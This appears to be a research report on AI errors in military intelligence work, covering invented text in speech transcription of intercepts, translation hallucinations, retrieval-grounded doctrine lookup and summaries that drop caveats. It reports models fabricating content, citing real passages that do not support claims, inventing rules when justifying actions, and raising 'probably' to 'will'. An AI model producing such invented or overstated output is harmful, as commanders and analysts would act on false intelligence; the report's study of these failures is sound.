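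Part of the disagreement comes from method. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal is better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. It also cites earlier work in which internal probability was the better guide on less common questions. Military questions are seldom common trivia, so Meyer's figures probably overstate how well stated confidence would work for this use.

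A confidence score also needs to be tested on the kind of question it will be used for. Moon tried letting software decide when a model should abstain, based on the model's internal probability that its answer was correct. He tuned the cut-off on one set of trivia questions, but on another set, at t = 0.75, this method did worse than offering the models the option "I abstain". Intercepted messages differ from trivia much more than the two trivia sets differ from each other, so a cut-off tuned on trivia may work even less well on them.

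Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree detects errors that vary but misses errors with a stable cause. In intelligence work, a false statement in an intercept could produce the same wrong answer every time. Such a statement is one possible origin of the error about the Chinese ship.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Suppose a staff tests a model with 100 questions about a set of logistics reports. The reports contain the answers to 80 of the questions but not to the other 20. The model answers 90 questions, including 12 that it should have declined. Each answer makes five claims, for a total of 450. Checkers find 27 unsupported claims in 18 of the answers. These 18 include all 12 answers that the model should not have given.

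| Hallucination rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 18 of 90 answers contain an unsupported claim | 20% |
| Per claim | 27 of 450 claims are unsupported | 6% |
| Per question the model should have declined | 12 of 20 such questions got an answer | 60% |

All three figures are correct, and all are in use or easy to defend. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), for example, uses the third definition. A seller advertising this model at 6% and a critic condemning it at 60% could therefore both be honest.

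The error rate per claim can make a document seem more reliable than it is, because a commander reads whole pages and each page contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 6% chance of being unsupported, a page with 30 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 84% of the time (1 − 0.94³⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that figure.

Even rates "per answer" may not be comparable, because some testers divide by all the questions and others only by those the model answered. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of all SimpleQA questions incorrectly, but 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second number. None of these rates includes omissions.

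## Invented content in transcription and translation of foreign-language material

When an army intercepts a radio call in Arabic or Russian, someone has to transcribe it and translate it into English. Models now do much of this work, and they can introduce false content before any analyst reads the text. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who says his military uses Microsoft's Azure platform to transcribe and translate phone calls and audio messages from mass surveillance.

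Nearly all the public evidence on transcription and translation errors comes from civilian recordings, such as medical interviews, company earnings calls and sentences read aloud. Some studies deal with radio speech, including *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) and *A Database for Research on Detection and Enhancement of Speech* (2021), which covers shortwave transmissions. But no public test appears to measure how often models invent content in real military intercepts. The civilian evidence shows what can go wrong and under which conditions, but an intelligence agency's own system may make fewer errors because of special training, or more because of bad audio.

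### How a recogniser writes words nobody spoke

Many modern speech recognisers have two parts. An encoder converts short slices of the recording into numbers that describe the sound. A decoder then writes the text one token at a time, much as a chatbot does, except that each probability also depends on the audio:

P(next token | audio, text so far)

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) offers an explanation for the text invented by Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recogniser, whose large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. On this account, the audio determines almost every word choice when speech is clear, but when the audio is weak, the decoder relies more on the text so far and continues with whatever usually comes next. To leave a silent recording blank, the decoder has to stop before it writes a word, and Zolkepli thinks stopping is what it does worst.

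When Zolkepli played Whisper large-v3 recordings without any speech, it produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, both figures rise to 100%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on speechless audio. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), reports 40.3%. The measured rate clearly depends heavily on the choice of sounds and the counting rule.

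Real speech can also give the decoder too little information, for example when the speaker uses a dialect. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. In one conversation a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." The invented sentence fits the mood well enough that a reader could miss it.

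Switching between languages causes errors because most speech recognisers select one language at the start and use it throughout. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Back to Basics* how such models then drop the foreign words or replace them with similar-sounding nonsense. They also found that models may complete a sentence when the recording stops partway through. If an intercept ends after "move the trucks", a model might add "tomorrow".

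Overlapping voices hide parts of each speaker's words. In *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, Loakes tested eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, chosen because it resembled a covert recording. The clip had four voices, instruments and a distant microphone. Whisper did best and got about half of the speech right. Loakes used only this clip and measured accuracy rather than invented content, so her result shows only how little usable information such audio can give a speech recognition system.

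Some designs seem less prone to fluent invention. For *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 utterances, most of them degraded or accented, through two speech recognisers with designs unlike Whisper's. An automatic rule flagged 185 transcripts from one and 116 from the other as very different from the spoken words. A language model used as a judge classified only one of the 185 and eight of the 116 as fluent, off-topic invention. Most of the others were ordinary mishearings. The rule missed some inventions, but inventions overall still appear to have been rare.

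### The first large study of Whisper

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large outside test of Whisper in *Careless Whisper*. They used nearly 40 hours of English interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury, and with a control group. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper once in April and once in May 2023. They then checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

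These segments produced 312 transcripts with invented content, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Some described violence, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated an authority such as a newscaster. One speaker had mentioned being cared for by three men. Whisper invented names for two of them, made the speaker's uncle the leader of "the related units" and added, "So I was able to command the inmates." An analyst using that transcript to map an armed group would have wrongly added two named members and a family tie.

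Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the control group (1.2%), probably because speakers with aphasia take longer pauses, which also occur in radio traffic.

The 1.4% figure is out of date because Whisper has since improved. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The figure was probably too low even for 2023, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

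Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions in the products of five other companies and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the competitors, since the researchers had chosen the 187 segments because Whisper failed on them. But *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, reports a similar result without that selection. Inventions appeared in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts and in none from the other five services. These transcripts date from October 2023.

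### Measurements on newer systems

The problem is not specific to OpenAI's models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to compare recordings of earnings calls with transcripts from seven models, three of them from Nvidia. Each model invented words in between 21% and 44% of the recordings. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers picked recordings on which the models disagreed. A language model graded the severity of the inventions and, for at least six of the seven models, rated more than a quarter of them severe.

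Newer speech recognisers often attach an audio encoder to a large language model. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two audio-language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. Hallucination was rare on parliamentary speech but reached 20% on CALLHOME, a set of noisier telephone conversations. CALLHOME is probably the closest of all these tests to intercepted calls.

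Speech recognisers that contain a language model also make new kinds of error. According to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), they sometimes translate a passage they should transcribe, or carry out a spoken command instead of writing it down.

Tay and colleagues tested seven systems in four languages and had a language model judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. The table gives results for four of the systems on speech that mixed English with another language.

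| System | Chinese and English | Japanese and English | Korean and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7% | 6.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 12.0% | 17.9% | 36.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.9% | 23.6% | 38.0% |
| Nova 2 | 68.4% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best here, but it still hallucinated on 25.6% of Japanese recordings that stopped partway through. On Mandarin with regional accents, it got 62.5% of the characters wrong, while the older Qwen2-Audio got only 7.5% wrong. A model's good result in one language or setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another. Newer models may do better, but a staff would need to test them on the languages and radios it uses.

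### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually report a recogniser's accuracy as its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a 50-word intercept includes the sentence "We will not move the launchers before Friday", and the speech recogniser omits "not". If that is the only error, the transcript's word error rate is 1/50, or 2%. That seems excellent compared with the 5.7% that the seven systems in Tay's test averaged on clean sentences read aloud, but the transcript now means the opposite of what the speaker said. Another transcript of the same intercept could omit "the" five times and keep the meaning, yet its word error rate would be 10%.

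Speech recognisers can reverse a speaker's meaning. Tay and colleagues give the example of one that turned "no I can" into "no I can't". Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words.

Word error rate is also undefined when nobody speaks, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. A test that reports only word error rate therefore has to leave out speechless recordings, where Whisper invents the most text.

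### Translation

Machine translation has a similar weakness. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes hallucination as a well-known but unusual problem in which the output is fluent but partly or entirely unrelated to the source text.

Language models often invent content when translating languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations into English and found hallucinations throughout the output for Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases, a model invented its translations of an entire set of medical conversations. Some output was random, some was on topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some translated the sentence and then added to it. A few inventions were based on a single word in the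 source. Translations from Nigerian Fulfulde were better, but still not good enough to use. The analysis was preliminary and covered only a few languages, but a foreign military may suddenly need languages like these, since South Sudan and the Lake Chad region have both had long armed conflicts.

Smaller errors can do as much harm because the rest of the sentence is right. Arabic script has no capital letters, and the name Amal also means "hope", so "Amal arrives tonight" could become "Hope arrives tonight". Context gives a model little help in telling a spoken "fifteen" from "fifty", because the sentence usually makes sense with either number. Negation often depends on one short word or syllable. Common translation scores such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, give "not" no special weight, so they can hide a reversed meaning, as word error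 rate does.

In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a man's Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police saw the post, which included a picture of a bulldozer, and suspected that he was planning a vehicle attack. They arrested and questioned him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Evidence from military use is more limited. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Their article does not give the number of mistakes or their consequences.

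### Why the next analyst cannot see the error

If a model drops the "not" from "We will not move the launchers before Friday" while transcribing or translating it, the analyst receives a grammatical, plausible sentence and has no reason to doubt it. The "not" remains only in the recording, which is in a language the analyst may not speak.

Translation can also hide signs of a bad transcript. A Russian speaker would notice a garbled Russian transcript, but a translation model may turn it into a smooth English sentence. Whisper can also translate foreign speech directly into English text, leaving no foreign transcript to inspect. Where a human linguist would write "unintelligible", a model often supplies words anyway.

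Later checks that start from the English text will also miss the error, because they test only whether a summary is faithful to that text.

### Which defences work

The simplest defence is software that detects speech and cuts out everything else before the recogniser runs. This should prevent most text invented during silence, but it can also cut faint speech, and it doesn't prevent text invented in the middle of a conversation.

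Training a model to write nothing when no one is speaking has a similar drawback. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had included speechless audio in its training. It wrote words on only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of a set of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 69.8% for the original Whisper, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. An intelligence staff using it would see fewer invented words but miss more real speech. Zolkepli got better results by training on both speechless audio and spoken versions of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. His best model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, though it still wrote words on 47.8% of real-world recordings without voices.

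Comparing transcripts from two systems, or from two runs of one system, catches inventions that differ between them. It can miss shared inventions. Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases, including "okay" and "thank you", among the inventions of all seven models. In an intercept, an invented "okay" could make an unanswered order look accepted. Some models were also trained on Whisper's transcripts, so two products may share its errors. Comparison also raises false alarms. Sayed's two recognisers produced different transcripts for 67% of clean utterances and 95% of those with bursts of noise between the words, so a rule that flagged every disagreement would flag nearly everything on bad audio.

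Specialised detectors aren't yet good enough to replace the comparison. The best detector Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented content, and only 53.9% of its alarms were correct.

Linking each passage of text to the matching seconds of audio lets a doubtful reader check it, though the link does not find errors by itself. Linking also fits ODNI's rule that analysts should cite the most original source available in usable form. The link helps only if someone follows it, and in the Israeli system that Mednick and colleagues describe, a call's time, names and numbers appear with a person's profile, while listening to the audio takes an extra step.

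The best defence is a linguist who listens to the recording. Human listeners had an average error rate of only 4.7% on Tay's recordings, many of which the models failed on. People can also recognise coded meanings. The Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024) describes a Ukrainian soldier who heard a Russian order to "brew five Chinese tea bags" and knew that it meant preparing five Chinese-made artillery shells, which even a perfect literal translation would not have told the unit under fire.

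But linguists can't recover everything. On part of Loakes's rehearsal recording, the best 11 of 40 human transcribers got only 50% to 62% of the material right. Requiring review is not enough either if linguists have too little time to do it. The Israeli military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, yet the officer still saw mistakes. Linguists are probably also scarcest in the languages that models translate worst. An agency without a Kanuri speaker cannot check whether a fluent English translation matches what was said in Kanuri.

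## Doctrine lookup with retrieval grounding and the errors that remain

Staffs also ask models about doctrine, the official guidance on how their own force organises and fights. Doctrine should be easier for a model than an intercepted phone call, because editors have checked the text and many questions have an answer on one particular page. The hard part is finding that page. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, gathered 8,119 public documents from US military websites, none of them classified, to train and test a defence language model.

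Retrieval grounding, the usual solution, reduces errors, but those that remain often come with a citation to a real manual, so they look already checked.

### Assistants in use

The US Army already runs tools for doctrine lookup. Its AI integration centre released the chatbot CamoGPT in spring 2024, and 75,000 people were using it by August 2025, according to Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. The centre hosts open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* reported in January 2026 that CamoGPT draws on internal doctrine and training material, and that the Army would keep it as a research platform alongside GenAI.mil.

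VICTOR, a newer system, pairs a discussion forum for soldiers with a chatbot called VictorBot. The chatbot reads soldiers' posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which relies on an interview in WIRED. It also draws on the doctrine library, according to the Army's announcement, *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026). A first group of users began testing VICTOR in August 2026, and the Army aimed to open it to the whole force in the fall. By October the Army was also piloting a maintenance program that soldiers can query for repair references, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*.

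None of these accounts gives an error rate, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from research systems.

### From a PDF to a cited answer

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe, step by step, an assistant they built for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. It runs on one computer without an internet connection and uses a manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets to answer questions.

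Most manuals are PDFs, so software first has to extract the text, and this step often garbles tables. If a table lists a bridge's load limits for wheeled and tracked vehicles in two columns, a poor extractor can merge the columns and leave two numbers without headings. The Brazilian software handles tables and diagrams separately. It reads any lettering in them and uses a small vision model to describe each one in words, which keeps information that plain extraction would lose. But the description is itself model output, so if it gets the shape of an antenna wrong, the later steps will treat the mistake as part of the manual and cite a page number for it.

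The software then splits the text into passages. The Brazilian passages are 1,024 tokens long, and neighbouring passages share 128 tokens so that fewer sentences get cut in half. A rule can still end up in one passage and its exception in the next, especially when passages are very short. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) describes an assistant for the international rules on radio frequencies. Its search found the right text about 97% of the time when it returned seven passages of 700 words, but did clearly worse with passages of 150 or 300 words.

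When a question arrives, the software searches the passages. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the question. It works well for exact terms such as "Class V", the Army's label for ammunition, but a soldier who types "running out of shells" may get nothing useful. Vector search converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the question's list q with each passage's list p:

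similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The Brazilian system uses only vector search, while Park and colleagues give both kinds of search equal weight.

Neither score reflects whether a manual is still in force. The cover of the U.S. Army's *ADP 4-0, Sustainment* (2019) carries a notice that it replaces the July 2012 editions of *ADP 4-0* and *ADRP 4-0*, but the Federation of American Scientists' website still offers the U.S. Army's *ADRP 4-0* (2012). The old and new manuals cover the same subjects in similar words, so a search can easily return the older one. Park and colleagues dropped front matter from their collection because it contains little worth learning. That is sensible for training, but in a lookup tool, doing so would delete the notice on the cover.

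The Army described an error of this kind in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026). An AI tool generated a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and someone caught the error only because the test's creator was an expert on the topic. A soldier using the tool to learn the subject would probably have accepted the question. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* notes that it was unclear which data the Army's tools were drawing on. The old manual may have been in a searchable collection, or the model may have learned it in training, and deleting a file would fix only the first problem.

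Two current manuals can also disagree. The U.S. Army's *The 8 Principles of Sustainment* lists eight principles for keeping a force supplied and supported, which the Army calls sustainment: integration, anticipation, responsiveness, simplicity, economy, survivability, continuity and improvisation. Under the same heading, NATO's *AJP-4* lists five: responsiveness to requirements, reliability, collective, unity of effort, and integrity and ethics. An American officer on a NATO staff might need either list. A model that receives passages from both could merge them into a list that neither organisation uses.

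The search usually returns more passages than the model can use well. In the Brazilian system, it returns 20. A second model, called a reranker, reads the question and each passage and scores how well they match. The system then discards passages that score below 0.1 and keeps at most five. In the radio study, reranking raised accuracy by about one percentage point and took roughly 1.5 times as much computing time. But the score measures only relevance, so a long discussion of why sustainment matters can outrank the short paragraph that lists its principles.

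Finally, the model writes an answer from these passages and cites them. The typical error at this step is citing a real paragraph that does not support the claim. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of models on military law and rules, includes a self-defence rule that force may exceed the intensity of the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what is required. A model that cited the correct paragraph but left out the limit on nature, duration and scope would give dangerous advice with a genuine reference.

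VictorBot could make a different mistake by faithfully summarising and correctly citing a thread when the soldier who wrote the post was wrong or an enemy had planted it.

Sometimes the collection has no answer. The search still returns the nearest passages, and the model may well write an answer from them when it should reply that the manuals do not cover the question.

### Separating the two sources of error

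These failures fall into two groups, depending on whether the search found what the model needed. Call it a hit when the search delivers a current passage that answers the question, and a miss otherwise. A passage from a superseded manual is then a miss, even if it looks perfect. The share of questions that end in a wrong answer is

residual error = P(miss) × P(wrong answer given a miss) + P(hit) × P(unfaithful answer given a hit)

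In an invented example, the search fails to find the relevant passage for 10% of questions, and the model answers 60% of those wrongly. When the search finds the passage, 3% of the model's answers are unfaithful to it. The remaining error rate is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.06 + 0.027, or 8.7%. The 10% of questions where the search fails account for more than two-thirds of the errors.

Those figures assume that the collection contains an answer to every question. If 20% of questions have no answer there, each of these is a miss, so P(miss) rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, and the residual error becomes 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.03, or about 19%. A tester who uses only answerable questions would report less than half the error rate that users experience.

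When retrieval misses the relevant passage, a model sometimes still gives the right answer from memory. The formula counts this as a success, even though a reader who follows the citation will not find the answer there.

### What the tests found

The radio study gives the clearest evidence that retrieval helps. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own and 70.9% with retrieval. When El Kassimi and colleagues gave it the full documents without a search, it got only 59.6%. Having the right clause in a very long text apparently helped little, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may read long documents better. Retrieval also helped some models more than others, adding 23 percentage points for one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but only 3 for a related model with 1.5 billion.

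The same study suggests that a model can still make many errors when retrieval finds the right text. If GPT-4o used the retrieval setting that found the right text 97% of the time, misses can account for at most 3 of its 29 percentage points of error. The other 26 points would be errors made with the right text available, or about 27% of successful retrievals. The corresponding rate in the invented case above was 3%.

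Part of that gap probably comes from the test. El Kassimi and colleagues counted retrieved text as a hit when it reached 70% of the greatest possible overlap with the reference text, so a hit could still lack the decisive clause. One language model wrote the questions and another screened them. People removed only the obviously illogical ones, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

Lawyers had already met this problem. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that search real cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. One tool answered a question about abortion law with a legal standard that the Supreme Court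 had overruled in 2022, an error equivalent to quoting a superseded manual in doctrine lookup. These products have changed since, so the rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are the same.

SALUTE allows a similar comparison on military material. Park and colleagues drew 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open ones from US doctrine and defence news. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored 77.3% alone and 80.9% with retrieval. Without retrieval, Salute-LLM, a model of the same size that Park and colleagues had trained on military text, scored 86.0%, and GPT-5 scored 92.2%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because they had used it to decide which questions to keep.

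Park and colleagues removed from the search collection every passage they had used to write a question, so the search could return only related passages. They removed the source passages to prevent leakage, which also keeps the comparison with Salute-LLM fair, because that model had not trained on those passages either. The 80.9% therefore measures how well a small model answers four-option questions when its search cannot return the source passage, though other manuals often repeat the point. It does not measure how a lookup tool would perform with the right manual in its collection, so the comparison does not establish that training on doctrine beats looking it up.

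The quality check on SALUTE's questions was also lenient. Five practitioners from a defence company accepted all 400 sampled questions, but the rules let each of them pass a question that failed one criterion, even if that criterion was factual accuracy.

ARMOR 2025 tests what models know without access to documents. Johns and colleagues gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and military ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Johns and colleagues also write that some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify actions. They give no rate and scored only the chosen letter, so the study doesn't show how common invented rules are. The high scores are also only limited reassurance, because the questions on rules of engagement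 came from Marine Corps teaching material. Commanders issue specific rules for each operation, and a model cannot know those from its training.

The Brazilian pilot compared a retrieval-based assistant with four image analysts on a ten-question test. The analysts, who had the manual at hand, scored 10, 10, 10 and 8. The assistant scored 8, equal to the lowest analyst's score, though Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score. With ten questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

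The assistant finished in 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts, but in that run it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a short justification, which an analyst would need to check the answer, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model dropped from seven correct answers to five when it had to justify them, although Dantas and colleagues had also changed the randomness setting between the runs. They have not yet tested analysts working with the assistant.

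### Comparing the remedies

The invented case shows how much each kind of improvement could achieve.

| Change | Calculation | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.03 | 8.7% |
| Half as many misses | 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03 | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers after a miss fall from 60% to 20% | 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.03 | 4.7% |
| Half as many unfaithful answers after a hit | 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.015 | 7.4% |

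With the figures suggested by the radio study, the last row would matter most, so a staff needs to measure hits and misses separately before deciding what to fix.

Edition control reduces misses. It requires someone to keep a list of the publications in force, mark each passage with its edition and status, and exclude old editions unless a user asks for them. The Brazilian software clears its stored search results whenever a manual changes, so users do not get results saved before the change. But it stores only the title, an identifier, the page and the type of content with each passage, so the search can still find the old manual unless someone removes it. Edition control costs little compared with training a model, and it is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the error in the Army's doctrine test. It does not settle conflicts between current manuals, so the software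 should also show which organisation issued each passage.

Passage-level citation links each claim to a specific paragraph. If the software attaches the reference from its own records, the model cannot invent one. That would prevent invented sources, which Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, an Army doctrine writer, calls the most common hallucination he sees. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, he gives the example of a 1994 Military Review article by a "Colonel Jones" that turns out not to exist. A real reference can still be attached to the wrong claim, so a person or an automatic claim checker has to compare each claim with the paragraph it cites.

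The U.S. Army guidance *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* tells users that a subject matter expert should always review answers from CamoGPT and a similar Air Force tool. This suits an office full of doctrine writers better than it suits VICTOR, which the Army wants to give instant answers to people such as a squad leader in the motor pool, who may have no expert nearby.

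Forced abstention addresses wrong answers after a miss by having the software refuse to answer when no passage scores above a cut-off, or when the passages do not contain the answer. In the invented case this gives the largest improvement, but the software may also refuse questions it could have answered. If it also declined after 10% of hits, the staff would get no answer to 9% of all its questions, even though the manuals could have settled them.

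The military tests show little about how well abstention works, because they mostly score it as failure. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as an error. In one SALUTE example, a small model declined to answer a question about a speech by the defence secretary and got a low score for failing to engage. This scoring creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in general benchmarks. A useful test would include questions that cannot be answered from the collection and give credit for "not found".

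Fine-tuning, or further training on military text, changes the knowledge stored in a model. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes an early Army attempt, a series of small models called TRACLM that were trained on more than 4,300 Army publications. The third version scored 69.9% on 577 questions from Army courses, compared with 60.8% for a general model built on the same base. Yet Llama 3 8B, a newer model without Army-specific training, scored 72.9%.

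Ruiz and Sell also printed a conversation to show how well TRACLM could reproduce doctrine. Asked for the eight principles of sustainment, it gave seven correctly and replaced "integration" with "Awareness". They called this answer "perfect recall". Both worked for the Army's research centre, and apparently neither noticed the error. If TRACLM had used retrieval and linked to the list, a reader could have found the error in seconds.

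A fine-tuned model also goes out of date. Ruiz and Sell downloaded their manuals in 2023 and 2024. Updating their model with a later edition would mean training it again, whereas a retrieval system only needs the new file. Fine-tuning may still help a model interpret military terms in the passages it retrieves. Park and colleagues could have tested this by giving Salute-LLM the same search tool as Qwen3-8B, but they report no such result.

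## Caveats and dissents lost when assessments are condensed

A summary can correctly cite the source of a claim but omit the doubts attached to that claim. Analysts express many of their doubts in intelligence assessments as caveats, which are statements that limit a judgment. Staffs shorten assessments at every level on the way to the commander, and caveats are tempting to cut because the main point still makes sense without them.

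### The parts that can disappear

An intelligence section might write this (invented) assessment:

> We judge that the enemy's 4th Brigade will probably attack across the river within ten days. We have low confidence in this judgment, which rests on one informant who has been right once and wrong once. We have had no imagery of the brigade's fuel depots since 3 May. The engineer staff disagrees and thinks the brigade is preparing for flood relief.

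A model then condenses it to two sentences:

> The enemy's 4th Brigade will attack across the river within ten days. Human-source reporting supports this judgment.

| Part of the judgment | Assessment | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "probably" | "will" |
| Confidence | low | missing |
| Source description | one informant with a mixed record | "human-source reporting" |
| Gap | no recent imagery of the fuel depots | missing |
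| Dissent | the engineers expect flood relief | missing |

Each of the two sentences has a matching passage in the source. "Will" is stronger than "probably", so it is strictly a hallucination, but a checker looking for invented facts may not flag it. The missing confidence level, gap and dissent are omissions rather than hallucinations.

The commander could have used the lost caveats to decide what to do next. An attack needs far more fuel than flood relief, so one drone flight over the depots might settle much of the disagreement, but a commander who reads only the summary has no reason to order the flight.

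### How often models overstate

No public test appears to measure how often models drop caveats from real intelligence assessments. The closest evidence comes from science and medicine, where writers also choose their hedges carefully.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models for three ways of broadening a finding: applying it to a whole category instead of the people studied, moving it from the past to the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. A military equivalent would be a model condensing "patrols encountered no mines in the valley in April" to "the valley is free of mines".

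Overall, the odds of a broad claim were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. The odds were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' odds of making a broad claim were 4.85 times the experts' odds. (The paper words this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained broad claims, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%.)

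Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would make a broad claim, though the effect depended on the model. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 made broad claims. DeepSeek's summaries of the same 100 abstracts did so in 46 cases after a plain request and in 87 after the request for accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24.

These results concern the scope of a claim more than its certainty, since a sentence containing "may" could still count as broad, and the newest models tested date from early 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly on newer models. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged which version of each sounded more certain. The judging model matched the average opinion of 129 people better than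 a typical person in the group did, though the people agreed only weakly with one another.

Paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and rewriting them as newspaper reports changed 44% to 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology example, the original said lung disease might explain a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase said that it did. Larger models did not reliably avoid this. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of paraphrased radiology sentences, only slightly less than the 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

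The radiology results are probably the better guide for intelligence, because both kinds of report use heavily hedged language to describe a particular case that the model knows nothing else about. The rates for radiology were lower, between 12.5% and 38.3%. When the models worked on whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty. But that figure excludes sentences that the models dropped altogether, and Belem and colleagues had not validated their whole-document method against human judgments.

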